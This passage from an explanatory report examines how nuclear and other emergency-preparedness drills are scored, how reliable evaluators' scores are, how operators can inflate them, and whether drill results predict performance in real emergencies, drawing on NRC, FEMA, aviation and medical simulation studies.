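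The arrangement can easily mislead outsiders. A plant whose staff performed badly could come out of the inspection without a finding if its evaluators recorded every mistake. "No findings" may therefore mean only that the plant is good at spotting its faults.

Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC now inspects how plants evaluate their drills every two years instead of every year. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the overall cut in routine inspection hours at 38 per cent and justifies it by the industry's improved performance. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, told the commissioners that NRC staff had dropped their plan to start by replacing the performance indicators and instead planned to review them one at a time from January 2026. The evidence for the cut included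 performance indicators, which is a slight concern for drills because operators' own evaluators produce most of the scores.

### Findings and ratings for local authorities

FEMA's evaluators check whether each organisation has met the criteria for the exercise, and don't give the governments around a plant a percentage score. They record each problem as one of three types. A Level 1 finding is a failure serious enough to raise doubt about whether the authorities could protect the public. A Level 2 finding is a failure that would not by itself threaten public health and safety. A plan issue is a fault in the written plan rather than in what people did. FEMA used to call Level 1 findings "deficiencies" and Level 2 findings "areas requiring corrective action".

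Findings are easy to act on because each one identifies something to correct. They are less useful as a score because the number of findings doesn't reflect how much was tested. A county that attempts 40 tasks and fails one gets one finding, and so does a county that attempts ten and fails one. An authority that agrees to do less in an exercise also has fewer chances to fail.

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program has four ratings. Evaluators apply them to a capability, such as warning the public.

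| Rating | Did players achieve the objective? | What else evaluators saw |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | Yes | No harm to other work, no added danger to anyone and no breach of plans or laws |
| Performed with some challenges | Yes | The same, but with room for improvement |
| Performed with major challenges | Yes | Harm to other work, added danger to people, or a breach of plans or laws |
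| Unable to be performed | No | |

Three of the four ratings mean that the players achieved their objective, but one of those three includes cases where they put people in danger. A county reported to have "performed" nine out of ten capabilities could therefore have endangered people in several of them.

The two systems can score the same mistake differently. Suppose a monitoring team sets out an hour late because the county's plan contains an old telephone number. FEMA's evaluators could record a plan issue, since the staff followed the plan. Under the four-level scale, the county would get a lower rating for the capability no matter who was at fault. FEMA's method is more useful for correcting the plan, while the rating more closely reflects what residents would have experienced.

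### A graded scheme for offsite authorities

The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Oversight of Radiological Emergency Response Programs*, a 2015 report by Randolph Sullivan and colleagues, proposed overseeing local authorities more like nuclear plants. Regulators would first look at how well a jurisdiction performed in drills and exercises, and would examine its plans and training only if it could not demonstrate adequate performance.

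The scheme divides the response into tasks, ranks them by their importance to public safety, and splits them into subtasks. How often an authority has to demonstrate a subtask depends on the task's rank and the cost of a demonstration. Evaluators rate each demonstration. Regulators combine two years of these ratings into one rating for each subtask and task, then combine those into a rating for the authority's whole emergency programme. They intervene more when the rating is worse.

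FEMA's findings mostly describe what happened on one day, so two years of ratings would give a much fuller picture. But any rule for combining them involves a choice about which failures matter. Suppose a county does nine out of ten tasks perfectly but fails to warn the public. An average would give it 90 per cent, while a rule that took the worst result would give it a fail. The roadblocks and shelters will do little good if nobody hears the warning. An average makes sense when one task can make up for another, as two routes out of a town can, but the worst result is a better guide when each task depends on the one before.

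A county that fails a task in the first year and then succeeds three times has probably improved, while one that succeeds three times and then fails may be getting worse. Both succeeded in three of four attempts, so regulators can't tell them apart from a two-year total unless they also look at the order of the results.

The NRC report concluded that the scheme was feasible but would probably need more resources than the existing system. Every additional demonstration needs players to carry it out and evaluators to watch it.

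### Whether the public gets out in time

Most scores treat each task separately. The 2015 report also proposed a test of the whole response, which compares the time people need to get away with the time they have. In its example, the release begins after 60 minutes and the plume of radioactive gas takes another 15 minutes to reach a district. The authorities therefore have 75 minutes. If the district takes 90 minutes to evacuate, the response fails even if everyone decides instantly:

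margin = (60 + 15) − (0 + 90) = −15 minutes

No amount of practice in classification would change this result. To change it, the authorities would have to start the evacuation earlier, speed up the traffic, or tell people to stay indoors. Perfect task scores would give them no reason to consider any of these options.

The test can also separate two teams with the same score. Suppose that another district takes only 45 minutes to evacuate:

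| Step | Slower team | Faster team |
|---|---|---|
| Plant classifies the emergency | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Plant notifies the county, with a recommendation | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| County decides and warns the public | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| People leave | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Total | 95 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Margin against 75 minutes | −20 minutes | +5 minutes |

Both plants would score 100 per cent on the NRC's indicator because their staff met every 15-minute limit, but only the faster team would get everybody out before the gas arrived.

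The drill at the chlorine works has the same flaw. The gas reaches the school at 10:10, but the secretary doesn't call until 10:20. The emergency centre could call back at 10:25 and still meet its five-minute limit, but by then the pupils would have been breathing chlorine for 15 minutes.

Pass or fail is still a crude score. If people leave the 90-minute district at a steady rate and the warning takes no time, five in six will be out when the plume arrives. If deciding and warning take 50 minutes, only 28 per cent will be out. Both responses fail, but the second leaves more than four times as many people in the gas. Evaluators would learn more from the number of people still in the district than from the margin alone.

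The answer also depends heavily on the assumed release. In an accident that took ten hours to develop, both teams would have succeeded easily. Evaluators could test the same recorded decision times against several fast and slow releases, which would take little extra work after the exercise. The evacuation time would still be an estimate, because exercises don't actually evacuate a town. The report suggests indirect measures for evacuation, sheltering and handing out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine.

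### Metrics for new reactors

Small modular reactors and other new designs can follow a separate emergency-preparedness rule, which the NRC finalized in 2023. Companies that use it have to propose their own performance metrics. In *Request for NRC Staff Feedback on Proposed Metrics*, Young (2023) sent the NRC a set that NEI had drafted for these companies.

The draft covers more of the response than the current indicator does. Staff would have to show that they can bring the damaged reactor to a safe state, improvising if the procedures don't work. They would also have to continue the response through at least one shift change, which Lochbaum wanted ordinary exercises to include.

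It also replaces percentages with counts, because new plants would produce too little data for meaningful percentages. Each metric typically has two objectives, such as classifying the emergency and limiting the damage. The operator counts its failures on either objective over the previous eight quarters. Zero or one failure is rated Green, and two or more are rated Yellow. Evaluators judge each objective on the drill as a whole, so one mistake doesn't necessarily mean failure.

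Counting failures discourages extra drills, whereas the current indicator encourages them. Suppose a team has an 80 per cent chance of meeting an objective on each attempt. With the minimum of four attempts in two years, two for each objective, it would be Green about 82 per cent of the time. With eight attempts, it would be Green only about half the time. An operator that wanted to stay Green would therefore do best to hold no more drills than required. NEI could avoid this by fixing the number of attempts that count, or by allowing more failures as the number of attempts rises.

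A Yellow result would also be fairly easy to clear. The operator would have 90 days to run a drill, which could be quite small, showing that its corrections had worked. The metric would then return to Green in the next quarter. Under the current indicator, a failure stays in the score for two years. A repeated Yellow might bring more NRC oversight.

Young expected companies to adapt the metrics to their own designs and submit them with their licence applications, so he did not ask the NRC to endorse them. In February 2026, King described the NRC's oversight programme for advanced reactors as still under development. The NRC had not decided whether these plants would have resident inspectors. Until the programme is finished, a company can propose what would turn its plant Yellow without knowing how the NRC would respond.

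## How far the scores can be trusted

A county that scores 88 per cent in one exercise and 94 per cent in the next hasn't necessarily improved, because drill scores contain error. Each score depends partly on how strict the evaluator was, how hard the scenario was, how experienced the shift was, and luck.

If these errors are independent, their squares add up. In an invented county, the evaluator, the scenario, the shift and luck make scores vary with standard deviations of 4, 5, 3 and 6 percentage points:

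total error = √(4² + 5² + 3² + 6²) ≈ 9.3 points

The county's six-point gain could easily be noise. A second evaluator would cut the error only to 8.8 points, because both evaluators would watch the same people handle the same accident. The average of four exercises with different evaluators, scenarios and shifts would have an error of 4.6 points. If one evaluator scored all four, the error would be 5.8 points, because averaging doesn't cancel out one person's strictness.

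### Strict and lenient regions

FEMA's exercises around nuclear plants give some idea of how much evaluators differ. For its 2015 report on overseeing local authorities, the NRC reviewed 288 after-action reports from 1999 to 2012 and averaged the findings in each FEMA region. The more serious findings were called deficiencies.

| FEMA region | Lesser findings per exercise | Deficiencies per exercise | Lesser findings for each deficiency |
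|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.20 | 0.69 | 16.2 |
| III | 8.30 | 0.49 | 16.9 |
| II | 6.70 | 0.15 | 44.7 |
| IX | 5.82 | 0.09 | 64.7 |
| X | 5.20 | 0.00 | No deficiencies |
| VII | 2.20 | 0.40 | 5.5 |
| V | 2.04 | 0.07 | 29.1 |
| VI | 1.54 | 0.28 | 5.5 |
| IV | 1.03 | 0.06 | 17.2 |
| All | 3.81 | 0.21 | 18.1 |

Evaluators in Region I (New England) recorded about eleven times as many findings of each kind as evaluators in Region IV (the south-east). An exercise with five lesser findings would have looked good in New England and poor in the south-east.

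The NRC suspected that some regional staff were readier to issue findings than others, but it cautioned that the authorities' performance may really have varied by region. Exercise size could also matter. A region where thirty towns take part in each exercise would collect more findings than one where three counties do, even if the evaluators were equally strict and the authorities equally good.

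The last column shows that Regions VI and VII had one deficiency for every five or six lesser findings, while Region IX had one for about every 65. Region IX's ratio is probably based on very few deficiencies, but neither performance nor size easily explains the differences between regions. These differences suggest that regions used different thresholds for classifying a finding as a deficiency.

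A plant's owner has good reason to care whether a problem is rated a deficiency or a lesser finding. After a deficiency, the state has 120 days to correct the problem or provide a timetable for doing so. If the problem persists, FEMA withdraws its finding that the authorities can protect the public, and the NRC may eventually have to decide whether the reactor should shut down. Several deficiencies were for public warnings that went out only a few minutes after a 15-minute deadline. Another was for a school that evacuated its children at the Alert stage, earlier than the plan required. Because of what a deficiency might lead to, an evaluator could reasonably treat a three-minute delay as a lesser finding, though it would be just as reasonable to stick to the deadline.

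FEMA could tell whether regional differences in scores come from strict evaluators or weak authorities by sending evaluators to other regions, or by asking evaluators from every region to score the same recorded exercise. According to the NRC, GAO noted in 2013 that the NRC's own oversight findings also varied by region, and the NRC acknowledged the variation.

### Tools for consistent scoring

Researchers, mostly in public health, have tried to make scores more consistent by giving evaluators standard questions, but there is little research. The review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* started with more than 400 records and found only 15 studies that met its criteria.

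Gebbie, Valas and colleagues (2006), in *Role of Exercises and Drills in the Evaluation of Public Health*, used a Delphi panel to decide what to score. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions in successive rounds until a common list emerges. The researchers recruited 26 experts, of whom about 19 replied in the first round and 14 in the second, and produced a menu of 46 criteria in nine categories for judging a local health agency. They wanted such criteria partly because a badly evaluated exercise can do more harm than good if it creates a "false sense of security".

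In *Enhancing Public Health Preparedness* (2005), Shugarman, Eiseman and colleagues developed 14 criteria for judging whether an exercise was well designed. They found the criteria reasonably reliable when they applied them to 37 exercises. The criteria are useful for rejecting poor exercises, but their reliability doesn't show whether evaluators would agree on how well the players performed.

Studies of scoring tools often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to related questions are correlated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. A high alpha suggests that the questions measure something in common, but two evaluators could still give the same team very different scores.

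Agreement between evaluators needs a separate measure, because evaluators who pass nearly everything will usually agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two evaluators each passed 90 per cent of tasks at random, they would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two evaluators with the same pass rates who agreed on 88 per cent of tasks would have a kappa of only about 0.33, or (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82).

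*Studies evaluate hospital disaster drill tools*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how Amy Kaji and a colleague tested a form developed by Johns Hopkins University at a regional hospital drill in Los Angeles in November 2005. They coded 200 of its items as showing better or worse preparedness. The items were highly consistent with one another, but scores varied widely between pairs of observers. Possible reasons were ambiguous items, poor observer training and unfamiliarity with disaster response. The observers were fourth-year medical students, which makes the last two reasons plausible.

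Kaji's team also compared three ways of judging six of the hospitals. The form and a video analysis of teamwork ranked them similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. A survey of plans, training and supplies had little correlation with the form (0.15) and a modest negative correlation with the video analysis (−0.34). With only six hospitals, even 0.82 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, the survey would not have identified which of these hospitals did well in the drill.

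### Asking participants and reading logs

Having participants score themselves is much cheaper than using outside evaluators. In *Inter-Agency Communication and Operations Capabilities during a Hospital Functional Exercise* (2010), 154 staff from nine Massachusetts hospitals answered a questionnaire about a June 2008 exercise. The final version had 22 questions, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.83 on every scale. Agreement between participants and external evaluators was moderate to good, which is encouraging for a single exercise.

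Evidence from elsewhere on participants' self-assessments is mixed. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises*, cite a European warning that participants tend to view their own behaviour favourably, but also studies in which participants agreed well with outside observers and one in which they judged themselves more harshly.

One questionnaire, with about 90 statements and a six-point scale, measures what health staff think of an exercise and of their own preparedness, not how well they perform. Its developers tried it on 97 participants in tabletop exercises and 238 in operational ones in England. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.67 or higher for nearly every group of questions, but below 0.5 for a pair about stress.

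The researchers also checked whether people gave the same answers two weeks apart. Only 27 people completed both rounds, including nine of the 73 participants invited from one exercise. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near zero mean almost none. Opinions about the organisation's preparedness were stable, at about 0.8 to 0.9. Answers about whether the scenario had triggered actions related to the objectives scored −0.375, which means the first answers did not reliably predict the second. The researchers had reworded some questions between the experts' two rounds, which may explain part of the instability.

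The answers also show why confidence is a poor substitute for a performance score. Before the tabletop exercises, staff rated their confidence that their organisation could respond effectively to a major incident at an average of 4.65 out of 6. They gave only 2.97 for whether their department had the equipment to deal with many casualties.

Computer logs record what teams do without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 76 learners in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. In exercises of roughly 90 minutes, teams investigated simulated attacks, used simulated tools and answered emails from invented colleagues. The software recorded which of up to 18 milestones each team reached, such as blocking a suspicious address.

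A statistical model that used the teams' emails and logs separated completed from missed milestones fairly well. Given one of each, it would rank the completed one higher about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers also labelled each email by the level of thinking it demanded, but those labels alone did little better than guessing, at 54 per cent. Each step of mismatch between the level a milestone required and the level in the team's emails cut the odds of success by about a third, but such factors explained only 4 per cent of the variation.

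Kappa for pairs of coders ranged from 0.56 to 0.68, which is respectable, but it measures agreement on labelling emails, not on scoring teams. The model used what a team did in the run-up to each milestone to estimate whether the team reached it, so it resembles an automatic evaluator more than a forecast. An exercise organiser could use a similar model to find where a human evaluator's marks don't match the logs.

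### One scenario and one shift

Better scoring can't correct for exercises that cover too narrow a range of accidents. Suppose a plant team classifies slow accidents correctly and on time in 98 per cent of cases, but fast ones in only 70 per cent. It would average 91 per cent over three slow exercises and one fast one, and 98 per cent over four slow ones. More slow exercises would make the 98 per cent estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the lower rate for fast accidents. Regulators reduce this problem by requiring variety across the eight-year cycle, but if only one exercise in that time is fast, they will learn little about how the team handles fast accidents.

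The choice of shift causes a similar error. If a plant has five shifts and one is weak, an exercise with a randomly chosen shift will miss the weak one four times in five. Four exercises in a row will miss it about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). If the plant chooses the shift, the weak one may never be tested. Even a rotation would need ten years of graded exercises to cover all five, and by then many of the people on the first shift tested would have left.

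The NRC's participation indicator gives more people a turn in drills, but someone who took part alongside strong colleagues may do much worse with their usual team. Drawing the shift by lot would prevent the plant from choosing which one is tested. Plants could also measure the difference between shifts directly by giving every shift the same short task in the same month, such as classifying an accident from a set of readings, and scoring the results.

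### How many clean drills a claim needs

Chance would still limit what a good result supports, even with perfect evaluators and a complete range of scenarios. If a team succeeds in each exercise with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the team is at least 90 per cent reliable, n has to be large enough that a team with p = 0.9 would produce such a run no more than 5 per cent of the time:

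0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9 ≈ 28.4

The team therefore needs 29 successes without a failure. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Claim | Successes needed without a failure | Time needed at one exercise every two years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 per cent reliable | 14 | 28 years |
| At least 90 per cent reliable | 29 | 58 years |
| At least 95 per cent reliable | 59 | 118 years |
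| At least 99 per cent reliable | 299 | 598 years |

A claim of 90 per cent reliability requires 29 exercises if none fails, 46 if one fails and 61 if two fail. A single exercise without a failure supports only a claim of at least 5 per cent reliability. Four such exercises, a full eight-year cycle, support a claim of about 47 per cent.

A sensible regulator would have more confidence in the team than these numbers alone support, because the calculation ignores everything else known about the team. Training records, practice drills and results from similar plants can justify that extra confidence, but how much they justify depends on the quality of that evidence.

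Drills on short tasks can produce the required number of results much faster. The chlorine works could test its emergency contact list every week and have 29 results in under seven months, or 299 in under six years. Nuclear plants also seem to have plenty of data if every scored opportunity counts separately. Eight full-scale drills with eight opportunities each give 64 results in two years, more than twice the 29 needed.

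Opportunities in the same drill are not independent, however, because they share a team and a scenario. A standard correction is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of opportunities in each drill, and r is the correlation between their results. Borchers and colleagues found that about a fifth of the variation in computing students' milestone success lay between teams. Nuclear crews may not resemble computing students, but this gives a plausible value to try for r. With r = 0.2, the plant's 64 opportunities are equivalent to about 27 independent ones (64 ÷ 2.4). Two years of perfect scores would then fall just short of supporting a claim of 90 per cent reliability, the threshold for a Green rating.

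### How scores rise when performance does not

Chance can raise or lower scores, but most incentives raise them. Operators' own evaluators produce most of the scores in the NRC's drill indicator, and they can affect the result without cheating. At a hypothetical plant with 64 opportunities, 55 are clear successes, five are clear failures and four are borderline, perhaps because nobody is sure when the clock started. If the evaluators give their colleagues the benefit of the doubt on all four, the plant scores 92 per cent and is rated Green, but if they count all four as failures, it scores 86 per cent and is rated White.

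The NRC's main safeguard is its inspection of the operator's critique, which works best in graded exercises, where inspectors are present. For other drills, operators could keep time-stamped recordings and let outsiders rescore a random sample. The rate of disagreement would show how far the operators' own scores can be trusted.

An operator can raise its score more subtly by deciding in advance to count mainly easy drills. If a plant's staff succeed 98 per cent of the time in eight easy drills and 84 per cent in eight hard ones of the same size, the plant would score 91 per cent by counting them all and 98 per cent by leaving out the hard ones. The rule that operators must count graded exercises limits this. A public list of the formally assessed drills that the operator chose not to count would help more.

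Rehearsing just before a test temporarily improves the players and so raises their score. Suppose a team succeeds 95 per cent of the time in the week after a practice session, but 80 per cent a year later. If it rehearses just before the test, the regulator will see the 95 per cent rate, even though an accident could happen when the rate is 80 per cent. GAO's figures on mock attacks suggest that preparation can matter a great deal, since attackers won much less often at plants that had visibly prepared.

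Limits on repeated scenarios stop a team from practising the exact accident it will be graded on, but the team may still have practised more recently than usual. Unannounced drills address this problem. An easier check would be to repeat two or three of the scored tasks without notice about six months after the graded exercise, and publish both results.

Second attempts inflate scores too. Under the scheme the NRC set out in 2015, an authority that noticed its own mistake could repeat the activity immediately and still receive the top rating. This rewards people for catching errors, as they would need to in a real emergency. But if staff succeed 80 per cent of the time on each attempt and notice every mistake, a second attempt raises their success rate to 96 per cent. In a real accident, that attempt would take time. Evaluators could allow the repeat for its training value, keep the clock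 running and record both attempts.

### What a high industry average shows

The NRC's data from 1994 to 1997 gave an average success rate of about 96 per cent. With roughly 3,240 opportunities a year, chance alone would move the industry average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Averaging across sites doesn't remove errors they share, though. If every operator grades slightly leniently, or practises just before the graded exercise, the average will be too high by about the same amount every year.

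A high average is decent evidence that plant staff can usually classify an accident, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures on time when they expect a drill. The average is also useful for spotting changes in performance. If the rules and the mix of drills stayed the same, a fall from 96 to 93 per cent would be far too large to be explained by chance, even though 93 is still Green.

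The average is much less informative about any one site. If 50 sites scored 97.5 per cent and the other four scored 77, the industry would still average 96. A run of clean exercises has the same limitation. With about 27 graded exercises a year nationwide, the industry could collect 29 clean ones in 13 months, but they would support a claim about the typical site, not about any particular one.

Even at a typical site, where staff score 96 per cent on each action, a much smaller share of whole responses may be free of failures. If the eight or so opportunities in a full-scale drill were independent, staff would get all of them right only 72 per cent of the time (0.96⁸), so more than a quarter of drills would include at least one failure. If failures cluster, fewer drills would include one, but those drills would go worse. Operators already have the records to publish the share of drills without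 any failure, which would be more informative for a plant's neighbours than the average score.

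## Whether drill results predict real performance

A plant that scores 96 per cent on its drills every year, whoever the evaluator is, may still be good only at drills and not at handling real emergencies. Predictive validity is the degree to which drill scores forecast performance in real emergencies. Researchers have rarely measured it for emergency organisations, and most of the evidence comes from pilots in simulators and clinicians who practise on models before they treat patients.

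Cook and Hatala's *Validation of educational assessments* (2016) describes validation as collecting evidence on whether particular interpretations, uses and decisions based on a result are appropriate. On this view, a score can be valid for one purpose but not another. A drill result might be good enough for choosing which shift to retrain but much too weak for telling a town that it is safe.

### What a direct test would need

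A direct test would compare teams' drill scores with their scores in later real emergencies. Evaluators would score the same tasks under the same rules both times, preferably without knowing a team's drill score when they score its emergency response.

Suppose five chlorine plants each hold a drill and later have a real leak. Each plant must report the leak to the county within ten minutes of the first gas alarm.

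| Works | Minutes taken in the drill | Minutes taken in the real leak |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 13 |
| D | 8 | 16 |
| E | 10 | 21 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The five works came in the same order in the drill and the leak. The drill was much worse at predicting how fast they would be, since all five met the limit in the drill but only A and B met it in the leak.

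An inspector with time to visit only two of the works needs to know how they rank, and could safely rely on these drills for that. The drills would mislead parents at the school next door, who need to know whether the call will come in time. A high correlation between drill results and real performance would therefore support using the drills to rank the works, but would give little assurance that the call will come in time.

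### Why direct tests are rare

The first difficulty is that real emergencies are rare. At the 2020 rate, a US nuclear site declares one about every eight years, and by then many of the people whose drills were scored will have left. Aviation has the same problem. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that accidents have become so rare that even an excellent training programme has very few left to prevent. It suggests monitoring smaller deviations during ordinary flights instead. A chemical works could similarly time its response to every minor leak and false alarm.

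Real performance is also hard to score. A drill has an events list with the expected responses, but after a real leak somebody has to reconstruct what the supervisor knew and when. The number of people hurt matters most, but it depends heavily on the size of the leak and the direction of the wind, so a team that responds well can have more casualties than one that responds badly. Investigators also tend to write long reports about responses that went wrong, so good responses leave fewer records.

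Then there is the high pass rate. If 96 of 100 teams pass their drills, any comparison between passing and failing teams rests on four teams. Percentage scores help only a little if nearly all of them fall between 90 and 100. A standard formula gives the effect of a narrow range of scores on a correlation r:

narrowed correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is the spread of scores in the group divided by the spread among all possible teams. If r is 0.6 and u is 0.3, the correlation within the group is about 0.22. The drill would be just as good at telling competent teams from very weak ones, but the data would no longer include the very weak teams.

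Acting on drill scores can also make it harder to test whether they predict real performance. Suppose the ten weakest teams in a region get extra training because of their low scores, and become as good as the rest. Their old scores will no longer predict how they perform in real emergencies, even though the drills found the right teams and the region is safer. Researchers could partly avoid this by using each team's latest score, or by including some scores that nobody had acted on.

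### How measurement error hides a link

Unreliable measures make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The usual formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the drill score × reliability of the outcome measure)

Reliability here runs from 0, for a score that is all noise, to 1, for a score without error. Suppose a team's underlying skill in drills has a correlation of 0.6 with its underlying skill in emergencies. If the drill score has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of real performance has a reliability of 0.7, researchers would observe:

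0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 20 teams if the observed correlation were 0.6 and about 60 if it were 0.35. Even a study of all 54 nuclear sites in the United States, after a real emergency at each, could easily miss a useful relationship. Finding no correlation among a dozen teams is therefore poor evidence that drills are worthless.

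Averaging scores from several drills would make the measure more reliable. If one score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four comparable scores has a reliability of 0.8, and the observed correlation in the example would rise from 0.35 to 0.45.

Researchers can also reverse the formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. The estimate helps them decide whether better scoring would be worth the money. But a regulator who has only one noisy score for each plant has to work with the 0.35, because the 0.6 applies only to measures without error, which don't exist.

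### Pilots who expect the emergency and pilots who don't

Real emergencies are rare, so experiments can instead compare drills, making one much less predictable than another. Airline pilots are good subjects for this because they train for a fixed set of emergencies and usually know roughly what is coming.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and presented emergencies as the pilots had practised them. All 18 responded correctly. When the researchers then presented the same emergencies in circumstances that differed from the usual training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

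Eighteen successes without a failure would normally support a claim of at least 85 per cent reliability. Here that claim would have been true for the practised versions but false for the unfamiliar ones. Testing another 50 pilots on the practised versions would have made the researchers more confident, but they would have learned nothing more about the unfamiliar ones. Geven's explanation was that routine drills leave out recognising the emergency. The county official who prepares an evacuation order because a General Emergency always follows in drills also leaves this out.

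Landman, Groen and colleagues measured the effect of surprise more closely in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from stalls, in which the wings lose lift because the aircraft's nose is too high for the airflow. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once announced and once as a surprise, and about half had the surprise first. For the announced stall, the pilot knew it would come on crossing a landmark. For the surprise, the researchers told the pilot that a new part of the session, about illusions of motion, had begun. They then triggered the stall a few seconds before the landmark, just as the pilot looked away to rate how sick he felt.

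The researchers checked four parts of the standard recovery against the simulator's data.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when warned | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

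The pilots met 58 per cent of the criteria when warned and 25 per cent when surprised. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, and no pilot met more criteria when surprised than when warned. Every pilot still recovered both times without a dramatic loss of height, so an evaluator who scored only that outcome would have missed the effect of surprise on how well they followed the procedure. The average pilot lost about 190 feet more when surprised, which would matter a great deal near the ground but hardly at all at cruising height.

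The experiment probably overstates the effect of surprise in some ways, because the distraction accounts for some of the delay and the practice was short. Even the warned pilots missed many of the steps, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that full training might make pilots resistant to surprise. The experiment probably also understates the effect, because a real stall would add fear. The simulator largely failed to produce it, and the pilots reported nearly the same anxiety both times.

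Another experiment, at Delft University of Technology in 2018, suggests that higher practice scores can even go with worse performance later. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft of a largely unfamiliar type and practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind and the timing, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

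All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine faded during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. Of the eight pilots with predictable practice who didn't land on the runway, four lost control in the air. During practice, the varied group had been slower to identify the rudder failures, and at first the engine failures too, so judging the groups by their speed in practice would have favored the wrong one.

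The varied practice was harder, so its scores were never comparable with the others. Similarly, a county that rehearses difficult and varied accidents could score worse than one that repeats an easy accident, but might well be better prepared. However, the Delft pilots took the test right after their practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would last for the two years between graded nuclear exercises.

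Artificial scenarios may also teach bad habits. Controllers who block an early repair so that a release can happen are, in effect, making players practise failure. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested a version of this on two groups of 20 pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* One group repeatedly flew past alarms until the aircraft was stalled or close to stalling, and then recovered. The other took over from a paused simulator and had to recover at once.

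When both groups later met a surprise stall, they reacted about equally fast, in 2.4 and 2.5 seconds on average. Flying past alarms may have slowed the pilots by up to about a fifth of a second, but probably not by more. The pilots who had flown past alarms pushed the nose down less sharply and felt more pressed for time. They may have been slightly better at recognising a stall, but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers treat the whole study as exploratory. The results are mildly reassuring for exercise planners, but they don't confirm or contradict the Delft result, because neither group's practice was unpredictable.

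Much of this doesn't carry over to organisations. Two seconds matter in a stall but not at a plant that has 15 minutes to classify an accident. Plant staff can read a procedure, and a colleague may catch their mistakes, whereas the pilots in the stall experiments flew alone. But airline pilots spend far more time in simulators than most county officials spend in exercises, so the officials' performance could drop more when events differ from what they practised. Organisations also face surprises that have no equivalent in a cockpit, such as a deputy who has never done the job.

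The experiments therefore give good reason to expect worse performance in a real emergency than in a predictable drill, but they don't show how many points to subtract from a given drill score. For example, an evaluator couldn't use the fall from 58 to 25 per cent among pilots to correct a nuclear plant's score of 96.

### Single actions by one person

Evidence that drill scores predict real performance is strongest for single actions, many of them timed, and comes mostly from medicine. Hospitals treat patients every day, so researchers can score a trainee on a simulator and then watch the same person do the same procedure on a patient. A meta-analysis of research up to February 2013 found 33 such studies, with 1,203 participants. It grouped the studies by what they measured with real patients and pooled the correlations within each group.

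| Measured with real patients | Studies | Correlation with simulator score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinician did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long the clinician took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to the patient | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.51 means that the better of two clinicians on the simulator would also perform better with patients about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. The clinician with the higher simulator score would have better patient outcomes only about 58 per cent of the time, and the confidence interval for that relationship includes zero correlation.

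Measurement error could explain this drop. A patient's recovery depends on age, illness and the rest of the hospital's care, so it is a noisy measure of what one clinician did. By the formula above, the correlation would fall from 0.51 to 0.24 if patient outcomes were about a fifth as reliable as direct observation for measuring a clinician's performance, which is quite plausible. Alternatively, simulator scores may partly reflect skills that don't help patients much. Five studies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

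These correlations are encouraging for drills on short tasks, such as putting on breathing apparatus or closing a valve. They may slightly overstate how well simulators predict performance, because a high correlation is easier to get in a study that includes both beginners and experts than in one that compares competent staff with one another. Regulators mostly need to compare competent staff. The medical figures also reflect only how clinicians ranked against one another, so they don't show that anyone performed as well with patients as on the simulator.

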